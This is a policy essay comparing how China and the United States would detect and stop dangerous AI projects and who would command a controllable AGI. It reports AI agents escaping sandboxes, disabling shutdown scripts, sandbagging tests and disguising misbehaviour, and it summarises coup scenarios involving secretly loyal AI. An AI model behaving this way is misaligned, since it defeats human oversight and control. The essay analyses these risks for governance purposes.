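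A clean public record is weak evidence that Chinese labs are safe if the public would be unlikely to hear of an accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that an agent at a Chinese lab has broken out and caused serious damage. If the public would hear of such an accident 90 percent of the time, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 9 percent. If the public would hear of it only 30 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 41 percent.

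The chance that an incident becomes public also depends on the victim. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. A foreign company attacked by a Chinese agent could also announce the attack, though it might not know whom to blame. An accident inside a Chinese lab, or at another Chinese company, would be much easier to keep quiet. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence that Chinese agents haven't attacked a large foreign company than that they haven't escaped inside China.

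## Whether each government would notice danger and stop a project

For a government to stop a dangerous AI project, someone has to detect the danger and report it to a person with authority, that person has to believe the warning, and someone has to halt the work.

The project continues if any of these steps fails, so the chances multiply. In a hypothetical case, China has a 50 percent chance of detecting a danger, a 40 percent chance that the news then reaches senior officials, a 60 percent chance that they believe it and a 90 percent chance that they stop the project. Its overall chance of stopping the project is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 11 percent. If the American figures for the same steps are 60, 80, 50 and 40 percent, the overall chance is about 10 percent.

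These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why the power to halt a project can matter less than it seems. If China were certain to stop any project its leaders thought dangerous, its total chance of stopping a dangerous project would rise only to 12 percent. Doubling the chance that news of the danger reaches those leaders would raise the total to about 22 percent. The United States would gain most from becoming more likely to halt the work.

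### Detecting the danger

In both countries, the developer is best placed to see a problem first because it can watch a model during training, but it can still miss one. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points out that none of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion alerted a researcher, and that their developer noticed nothing until one of the targets began tracking the attack.

The American and British governments have outside testers, CAISI and AISI, that might catch what a developer overlooks. China's self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing universities and institutes that began work in February 2025. It represents China in international discussions and advises the government, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found few signs that it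 tests models or does much else inside China. They think Beijing backed it mainly to have a voice in international discussions.

Some of its members do test models themselves, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues say that some of these tests look for output that Beijing thinks harms China's image, while others check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT observed in November 2025 that foreign tests concentrate more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese tests more on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values.

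Chinese researchers outside government are studying loss of control more directly. Shanghai AI Laboratory put 21 models in situations that might lead them to copy themselves, such as a cut in their computing resources. AI Safety in China reports that more than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. Its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a Fudan University study in which weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misbehaviour as legitimate work. If this pattern holds, misbehaviour will get harder to detect in both countries as models improve.

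Chinese officials know about the problem too. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, describes models that detect they are being tested and deliberately perform worse. It also describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and models that broke into real systems to improve their test scores.

An evaluator who could watch a model throughout training would be more likely to catch this than one who tests the finished product. OpenAI has pledged to match Anthropic's promise of full access for outside evaluators, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). China has no equivalent. Its standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping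 human control* (2026), but the developer chooses both the assessor and what to show it. The United States will have an advantage here if OpenAI and Anthropic keep their promises.

### Chinese rules mostly begin with public services

China has more national rules on AI than the United States, but few would require a company to tell anyone about a dangerous model it has not released.

| Rule | Force | What it covers |
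|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | Binding | Services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law (2025) | Law, but with no new duties for developers | State support for AI, ethics rules and risk monitoring |
| Ethics review measures (April 2026) | Binding | Projects at companies, universities and institutes |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Official guidelines, with a mandatory standard in preparation | Detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents |
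| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Risks from development through to use |

Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that under the Interim Measures a company may have to carry out a security assessment and file details with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before launching a service. After launch, it has to control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules.

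The regulator can also inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service. But a company that trained a much stronger model only for its own engineers would have no public service to file. AI Safety in China reports that Chinese legal scholars, writing in *Science* with staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, said the country's rules exempt scientific research and open-sourcing models. The exemption helps researchers, but it also covers the stage at which an AI might start improving its successors.

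The ethics review measures partly close this gap. The industry ministry and nine other bodies require companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministries removed that exception. In August the industry ministry said it was organising ethics review work in multiple cities, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

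A developer's own committee may carry out the first review, so its members might have to oppose a project that their employer badly wants. A review before training also can't detect abilities that appear during training. The measures will protect better against loss of control if officials require committees to review a project again when a model behaves unexpectedly.

Framework 3.0 addresses that situation more directly by recommending that developers validate safety during training. TC260 warns that AI is already beginning to improve itself, and that people may fail to predict or control where this leads. The framework is guidance without mandatory force, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. A company that needs regulators' permission to launch has a reason to take the framework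 seriously. TC260 also says that promoting innovation comes first.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, said the government wants firmer rules and will speed up work on legislation covering AI from development to use, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* adds that companies would get a transition period and be allowed to experiment under supervision. It is not yet clear whether the rules will apply to models that a company uses only internally.

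### Reporting it to someone who can act

TC260's September 2025 guidelines for AI emergencies sort incidents into four levels of severity and specify when Chinese companies should notify regulators. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, but not the discovery that a model is hiding its abilities.

She might also have reason to fear the consequences of reporting it. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned other doctors in a private chat about patients with a SARS-like illness. Police reprimanded him four days later for spreading false claims. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press in 2020 show that on 14 January the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that China faced its most severe challenge since SARS. Xi did not address the public about the outbreak until 20 January.

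Local police punished an early warning, and then national officials who understood the danger kept it from the public for almost a week. Both could happen with AI. City officials proud of their leading AI company might want to hide an accident there, and Beijing might want to hide one from foreign rivals. Beijing could still halt the project while keeping the accident secret, but developers elsewhere wouldn't learn that their own systems might have the same fault.

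The comparison with COVID may be too pessimistic about the first kind. Beijing can watch a few dozen AI developers more easily than every hospital in the country. If Shih is right that the party has people inside these companies, bad news would also pass through fewer local officials before reaching Beijing. But the party's people would have to recognise a technical danger, and they might share the managers' interest in hiding it.

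Since October Beijing has had another way to learn what its companies have built. It proposed export controls on advanced AI and, before making them final, immediately required companies to register any export of the listed technologies. Earlier revisions of the list had no such requirement, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban the export of AI that is very good at hacking, escaping from sandboxes and copying itself. To apply the ban, officials will need to know which models can do these things. But the registration requirement does not cover models that a company keeps in China.

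American reporting rules come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the Chinese rules mostly don't require. The law forbids developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1 million, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

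New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). This and other state AI laws may not last, because Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in December 2025.

People inside American companies can also go to the press. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, warned that people building advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger backed him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). In October, recently departed lab employees appeared before the New York City Council, KSAT reported in *AI industry insiders voice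 alarms to NYC council...* (2026).

These were warnings about AI in general, and revealing a specific accident that an employer wants to hide takes more courage. But an American engineer who reveals one can go to journalists, state officials and members of Congress, and a company would struggle to silence all of them. A Chinese engineer has fewer places to report it, and the authorities can delete what she publishes.

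### Believing the warning

Official Chinese documents have treated loss of control over AI as a serious risk since September 2024, when the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework said that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, a year later, added that an AI's intelligence might increase suddenly and unexpectedly.

CAICT, a think tank, was less worried. Its November 2025 report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, below data leaks from chatbots. The ranking considered the technology's maturity as well as the severity of the risk, and loss of control scored high only on severity. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

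Chinese officials have paid more attention to loss of control since then. In May 2026, guidelines from the CAC and two other agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents. In July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, senior CAC official Wang Lihong called on 1 September for particular vigilance about models that escape from sandboxes and attack real systems. Two weeks later, TC260 included such incidents in Framework 3.0.

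After the events of July, it is harder to argue that loss of control deserves low priority because it is unlikely, and the officials who regulate AI no longer discuss it only as a problem for the distant future. This doesn't mean that CAICT has changed its ranking.

Chinese policymakers still tend to see AI as a powerful technology they can govern with standards and state oversight. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised". Officials who expect every danger to have a technical fix may order a fix without stopping the training.

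CnAISDA could matter more in getting a dangerous project stopped than in detecting the danger. Its members include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize); and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Singer and colleagues think a recent speech by Xi suggests that the group may be influencing the leadership. If such people were convinced that a project was out of control, they could probably get China's leaders to listen.

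In the United States, the heads of the leading companies have issued some of the strongest warnings, but the president needs convincing. Axios quoted Trump in September as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

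COVID is a bad precedent for American leaders too. On 7 February 2020 Trump privately told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than a severe flu, and in March he admitted that he had wanted to play it down. He apparently believed the warning but was afraid of causing panic. He has also said for years that whoever leads in AI wins, so stopping a project would require him to abandon a public position.

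But in the United States, members of Congress and federal agencies can investigate a warning without convincing the president first. Axios and Reuters reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and that the Federal Trade Commission has been investigating several labs. If three such bodies each had an independent 30 percent chance of taking a warning seriously, the chance that at least one would do so is about 66 percent. However, they can demand documents and cause a scandal much more easily than they can stop a training run.

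### China's power to halt

Events in 2020 and 2021 showed that Beijing can stop Chinese technology companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before its shares were to begin trading. The listing would have been the largest in history.

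In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York, and then ordered app stores to remove its app. The same month, the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. China's technology companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value during this regulatory campaign, and none of them could block it in court.

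The crackdown is good evidence that Beijing has the power to rein in companies, but weaker evidence of what would make it use that power. Officials were worried about financial risk, data, the cost of education and the independence of rich businessmen. None of these cases required them to accept a technical argument about something that hadn't happened yet. They were also acting against payment apps and tutoring companies, whereas Beijing now counts on AI for economic growth and national strength.

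Officials locked down Wuhan three days after Xi's public statement, and under the zero-COVID policy they kept up mass testing and local lockdowns for almost three years. In the spring of 2022, they confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. This suggests that Beijing would accept severe disruption to keep an AI halt in force if it believed the danger was real.

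The Chinese government was much slower to change course. The Omicron variant spread too easily for lockdowns to contain it without excessive harm, but the government kept its zero-COVID policy until December 2022, after protests in several cities. It then dropped most of its restrictions within weeks, even though only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster.

This stubbornness at first favoured caution during the pandemic, but with AI it could favour either caution or risk-taking. If the leadership had decided that a project was dangerous, it would probably keep the project shut down even under pressure from industry. But if Xi had publicly called a project vital to the nation, officials might hesitate to tell him it had to stop, just as they hesitated to tell him that lockdowns were failing.

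China also has no law that says when the government should halt an AI project. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of a dangerous system under strict conditions, AI Safety in China reports. Beijing could act without such a law, as it did with Ant, but Zhou's proposal would still be useful because officials would have to decide in advance which warning signs are serious enough to justify a suspension.

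### Voluntary pauses in the United States

American companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by earning rewards) for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

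Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI announced a much wider pause in September, days after another of its agents got past its internet restrictions. The pause covered training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

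These decisions show that a company can halt valuable work without an order, even in a close race. But each company decided what to pause and when to resume. The pauses also followed embarrassing incidents, some of which were already public. It is harder to know what a company would do if pausing meant losing its lead and only its staff had seen the danger.

The federal government has done little to make the next pause more certain. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump calls it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026). An auditor could help detect danger, but the companies can ignore its advice.

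The US government has stopped dangerous research before. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, it suspended funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the suspension in December 2017. It could act quickly because it was funding the work. The leading AI companies are privately funded, so a company that didn't want to stop would probably fight a federal order in court. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a company but not stop its training.

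### What Beijing has rejected

A government that can halt a project may still refuse while a rival continues. Sacks claims that China has already turned down a slowdown, and Beijing's first reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In an editorial quoted by Channel NewsAsia, China Daily called the American proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance and compared them to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list.

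Zhao reads Guo's statement as an answer to the way Amodei described China. The statement took no position on any particular way of slowing down. Amodei's essay also called for tougher measures against China, which made the essay easy to reject as a whole. The next day, Guo called on all countries to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI doesn't get "out of control".

According to the Associated Press, an account linked to Chinese state media said the United States must first show that safety rules work on its own companies. This could be a sincere demand or an excuse for waiting. Washington could find out which by passing binding rules at home, but Trump says regulation would help China. Each government is therefore using the other's conduct as a reason to avoid a commitment, and Sacks's claim describes only one of them.

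### Faster to stop, later to learn

People who compare the two systems often conclude that China could stop a project faster but would learn of the danger later. The first weeks of COVID fit this well. Xi first spoke to the public about the outbreak 21 days after Li's warning, and the government locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, three days later.

Events in the United States in 2026 complicate both halves of the claim. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the July attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, so openness didn't make it quick to find out. But a company that wants to stop can do so as fast in the United States as in China. After the September incident, OpenAI announced its broad pause within about five days, without a government order.

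Beijing could stop an unwilling developer in days, while Washington might spend months in court or never try. The United States is more likely to learn about a problem that a developer wants to hide, because a victim, an employee or a reporter may reveal it. Neither advantage helps much if the developer itself hasn't noticed the problem.

Which system is better therefore depends on how the danger develops. If engineers at a lab saw worrying signs for a year while their managers insisted on continuing, their concerns would probably become public in the United States, and public pressure might then force a halt. In China, those concerns might never reach anyone with the power to act, although Xi would almost certainly halt the project if he heard them and believed them. If an AI could copy itself so widely within a few days that nobody could contain it, both governments would act too late,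 and safety would depend on what the developer had done beforehand.

China could get better at noticing danger, and the United States at stopping a project, without either copying the other's political system. Wang Ruomeng said in November that Chinese developers should disclose their risks, accidents and vulnerabilities, and a law that punished concealment would make the government less likely to learn of them late. Congress could give an American agency the power to suspend a training run. Trump and Xi also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, through which one government could learn of incidents that the other's companies had failed to report at home, if both governments were willing to admit to their own accidents.

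## Who would command a controllable AGI

If engineers solve the control problem and AGI does whatever its commander asks, the danger depends on who the commander is, how many other people have to cooperate, and whether anyone can take the power away.

### How the party reaches into companies

Companies build China's leading models, so if AGI were developed in China, a company would probably have it first. But the Communist Party has several ways to gain influence inside a company without owning it.

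The party committee is the most common channel of party influence over Chinese companies. The party's constitution requires a branch in any organisation with at least three full members, and company law requires companies to accommodate the branch's activities. In state-owned companies, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies it usually has much less formal power, but its members learn what the company is doing and can report it.

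The state also buys tiny stakes with special rights, usually called golden shares outside China. In 2021 a state-owned firm bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. A fund backed by the internet regulator, the CAC, took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Both subsidiaries handled media, so the shares are better evidence of control over content than over AI research.

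The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets. It also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty to help extends. But a company that considers an order unlawful can't challenge it in an independent court. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly survey by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC), cites a warning that the makers of Chinese apps must give users' personal data to the authorities on request.

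Licensing gives officials more leverage. Companies have to file their models with the CAC before launch, as China Media Project points out, so they have a reason to please the regulator in other ways.

The party can also put pressure on founders. Jack Ma largely disappeared from public view for about three months after his 2020 speech. In 2023 he gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 percent. Bao Fan, a banker to many technology companies, vanished in February 2023, and his firm later said he was helping the authorities with an investigation. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

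With these tools, Beijing could probably take command of a company's AGI soon after learning that it existed. Very few of the party's roughly 100 million members would have a say. Xi Jinping has removed the presidential term limit and filled the party's top committee with loyalists, so he would probably control the AGI.

### Where companies still bargain

Chinese companies sometimes resist the government. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Ant and Tencent were refusing to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. In 2025 the newspaper reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia's. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has since told investors that the company buys large amounts of restricted chips, according to a memo described by HRIC.

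The loan dispute also shows that such resistance can end in compliance. In September 2021, after the crackdown on Ant, the company's consumer lending service agreed to share data with the central bank.

These companies were protecting their data, their profits or their access to good chips. No leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused police or military work, although a private refusal might never become known. Foreign customers and investors may have some influence. When the research firm IPVM revealed in 2020 that Alibaba's cloud business had software for recognising Uyghur faces, Alibaba said it was dismayed and had removed ethnic labels from its products.

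### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in China's far west, is home to about 12 million Uyghurs, most of them Muslim. After several deadly attacks by Uyghur militants in 2013 and 2014, the government began a campaign of surveillance and mass detention there. Police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help decide whom to investigate.

Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials used with the platform and reverse engineered it with help from Cure53, a German security company. It published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The platform gathered data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and officials' visits to people's homes. It searched that data for anything its designers considered suspicious, such as a phone or car whose user wasn't its registered owner, a long trip abroad, or unusually high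 electricity use.

When the platform flagged someone, it sent an official to investigate. The official questioned the person, sometimes searched their phone, and entered the answers in the app. The app listed 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship. It also singled out 36 types of people, including those who had only collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm".

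Leaked government documents show that in one week in June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to what the government calls education and training centres, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Researchers estimate that the camps held a million or more people in total. The government said the camps taught job skills and prevented terrorism, and that everyone had left by the end of 2019. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

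In 2023 Human Rights Watch studied another part of the system, a list of about 50,000 files that police searched for on people's phones. Some of the files contained violent material, but many of those the police found were ordinary religious content, such as readings of the Quran.

The early system mostly applied crude rules and needed a huge number of people. More than a million officials took part in a programme of visits and stays with families in Xinjiang. Some of the people running the campaign doubted it. According to documents leaked to the New York Times, Wang Yongzhi, who led the party in Yarkand county, quietly released more than 7,000 people from the camps, and the party removed and prosecuted him. An AI running the camps would have kept detaining people.

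Newer tools need less human help. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who asked ChatGPT to help plan a warning system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. In July 2026, HRIC described a technique from China's police university that reads the electromagnetic signals a phone gives off. Its inventors say it can identify the apps in use even if the phone is locked and in airplane mode. Leaked documents suggest that China's national firewall can now identify which VPN someone is using.

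With a smarter system, the government might detain fewer people for using too much electricity, but it would also be much better at finding people who really did oppose it.

### American checks, and how far they have weakened

An American president who wanted to use AGI this way would face courts, a separately elected Congress, 50 state governments, a free press and the next election, although several of these checks have weakened.

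V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, scores countries using the judgments of thousands of experts. In its 2026 report, the American score for liberal democracy fell 24 percent in one year, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179, according to La Tercera's *Un declive “sin precedentes”*. V-Dem now classifies the United States as an "electoral democracy", which means elections are still free and fair but important checks on the government have broken down. It classifies China as an autocracy.

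*US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* (Stelter, 2026) reports that V-Dem blames the downgrade on a rapid concentration of power in the presidency and a Congress that now does much less to restrain it. V-Dem also thinks American journalists increasingly censor themselves. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founder, says Trump suppressed democratic institutions in one year, whereas Viktor Orbán took about four in Hungary (*EE UU pierde el estatus de democracia liberal*, El País, 2026).

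These scores depend on expert opinion, and experts who dislike Trump may judge him harshly. But even V-Dem's bleak assessment leaves a wide gap between the two countries. Freedom House, an American organisation, gave the United States 84 points out of 100 and China 9 in its 2025 report. That report covers the year before Trump returned to office, but the American score could fall a long way without approaching China's.

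Courts still rule against the president, though often narrowly. On 17 November 2026, an appeals court stopped the Pentagon from expelling a group of transgender troops (AP, 2026). Lawyers say the order covers only 27 people, and the Supreme Court had earlier allowed the wider ban to take effect. *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that the same appeals court then left a major expansion of fast-track deportations in place.

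The American government also has extensive surveillance powers. A 2008 law let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, including those exchanged with Americans. By the official count, the FBI searched this material for information about Americans up to 3.4 million times in 2021. After the FBI tightened its rules, the count fell to about 57,000 in 2023. Agencies can also buy people's location histories and other personal data from commercial brokers. AI would make all this data more useful, because no agency employs enough people to read it.

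Axios reported that in 2025 the State Department started using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas. That September, a federal judge ruled that the government's effort to deport pro-Palestinian students and academics violated their freedom of speech, the kind of ruling no Uyghur detainee could have won against Xi's government.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

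The clearest test of whether an American AI company can refuse its government came in 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks. It barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

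National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on 27 February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would shut Anthropic out of federal supply chains. Four days later, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive such a label, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

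The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a California court ruled for the company under a law that defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 against it under a law that also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, and that its good intentions made no difference. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now punish any contractor whose restrictions it disliked.

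The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected officials should decide, within the law, how the country defends itself. If a company could veto military decisions, voters could not remove the people exercising that power. But the government could have ended the contract and bought from another company. The court accepted Hegseth's claim that no milder measure was available, and noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public views on safety.

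In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider. They called the process a sham because Hegseth announced his decision before completing the review the law requires. They argued that no company can promise its products are safe if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant one because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

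A Chinese developer would be unlikely to survive a fight like this. Anthropic sued its government twice, won once and kept growing, while Ma lost his company's stock market listing after a speech. But Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from seeking AI without those limits elsewhere. The courts were also slow, and the 180 days had almost certainly run out by the time the appeals court ruled.

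### Power without cooperation

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks even stable democracies could become vulnerable to a takeover by a few people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), it shares Amodei's worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A leader may also decide against giving an order because they expect soldiers and officials to refuse it.

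AI that replaced these people could remove the obstacle in three ways:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could insist that military and government AI obey him. Forethought imagines robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the president, with no clear instruction about which comes first. In a crisis, they might carry out an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its AI build successors that secretly serve him. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to later ones, until some of them ran the army's robots.
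- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a coup or hack into an automated army.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next model and gradually come to use it for their own ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a group outside government might build an automated army from scratch.

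Automation would also weaken ordinary citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government can't do too much harm to the people from whom it recruits its soldiers and police, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Robot forces could put down a revolt, and a government that had them would also lose this reason for restraint.

All this requires AI far more capable than today's, and most of it requires armies and governments to hand over important work to AI. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious, but fears that war or competition would make them rush. A company or government that still had comparable AI might also be able to resist.

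People's refusal to carry out orders has been an imperfect check on leaders in both countries. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned, and the next official in line carried out the order. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The party imprisoned him, and other commanders took the city. But Nixon resigned within ten months, after pressure from Congress, the courts and the press, while the Chinese leadership kept power.

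### How much of the American advantage survives

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a seizure of power needs 20 key people and fails if any of them refuses. If each person has a 90 percent chance of obeying in the United States and a 97 percent chance in China, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent in the United States and 54 percent in China. If AI that always obeys replaces 15 of the 20, those figures rise to 59 percent and 86 percent, and the American advantage in resisting a seizure shrinks from 42 points to 27. If AI replaces all 20, the advantage disappears because nobody is left who might refuse.

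Real people watch each other before deciding, so one refusal might set off many more, or an early arrest might frighten everyone into obeying. The calculation also covers only the moment when someone gives the order. Before that, American institutions could decide what kinds of AI the government may use and whom that AI must obey.

| Check | Before the government relies on AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
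| Courts | Can block unlawful contracts and orders | Need officials or AI systems that obey rulings |
| Congress | Can refuse money and set rules for military AI | Has less hold over a president who needs few staff |
| Elections | Can replace the president | Need a loser who is willing or forced to leave |
| States | Can pass AI laws and run their own elections | May face stronger federal forces |
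| Press | Can publish what insiders reveal | Has fewer human insiders to talk to |

AI could even strengthen the American system if engineers trained it to refuse illegal orders. An AI that put the Constitution above the president might be more reliable than an officer who is afraid to disobey. But an AI that follows the law restrains a ruler only if the law does, so the same training would achieve much less in China, where the constitution enshrines the party's leadership and the army belongs to the party.

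The United States would keep a large advantage if it settled these rules before automating its army and government, but a much smaller one if it waited. Forethought recommends that developers write protections against coups into their models' rules and their government contracts, and hopes that technically enforced terms would be difficult for one leader to remove. The appeals court's Anthropic ruling is a bad sign because it lets the Pentagon treat restrictions trained into a model as a supply chain risk.

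Judges may defer even more in an emergency, which is when Forethought expects scrutiny to be weakest. When the Washington court refused to suspend the ban earlier in the year, it described the Pentagon's position as wartime procurement during an active conflict, Thubron reports. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, after the government had sent about 120,000 people to camps.

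Rivals inside the Chinese Communist Party could also lose what power they have. Xi still needs generals, security chiefs and provincial leaders, and loyal AI could let him rule without them. They have a reason to object while they still can, but China has no independent court or legislature where they could do so.

Preventing an American coup may also be more urgent than preventing a Chinese one, because the United States is ahead. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of building AGI first and China has a 20 percent chance, and the chance of lasting tyranny is 10 percent if the United States wins and 30 percent if China does. The overall risk of tyranny is then 8 percent from the United States and 6 percent from China, even though a Chinese win would be three times as likely to lead to it.

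### What the historical records can predict

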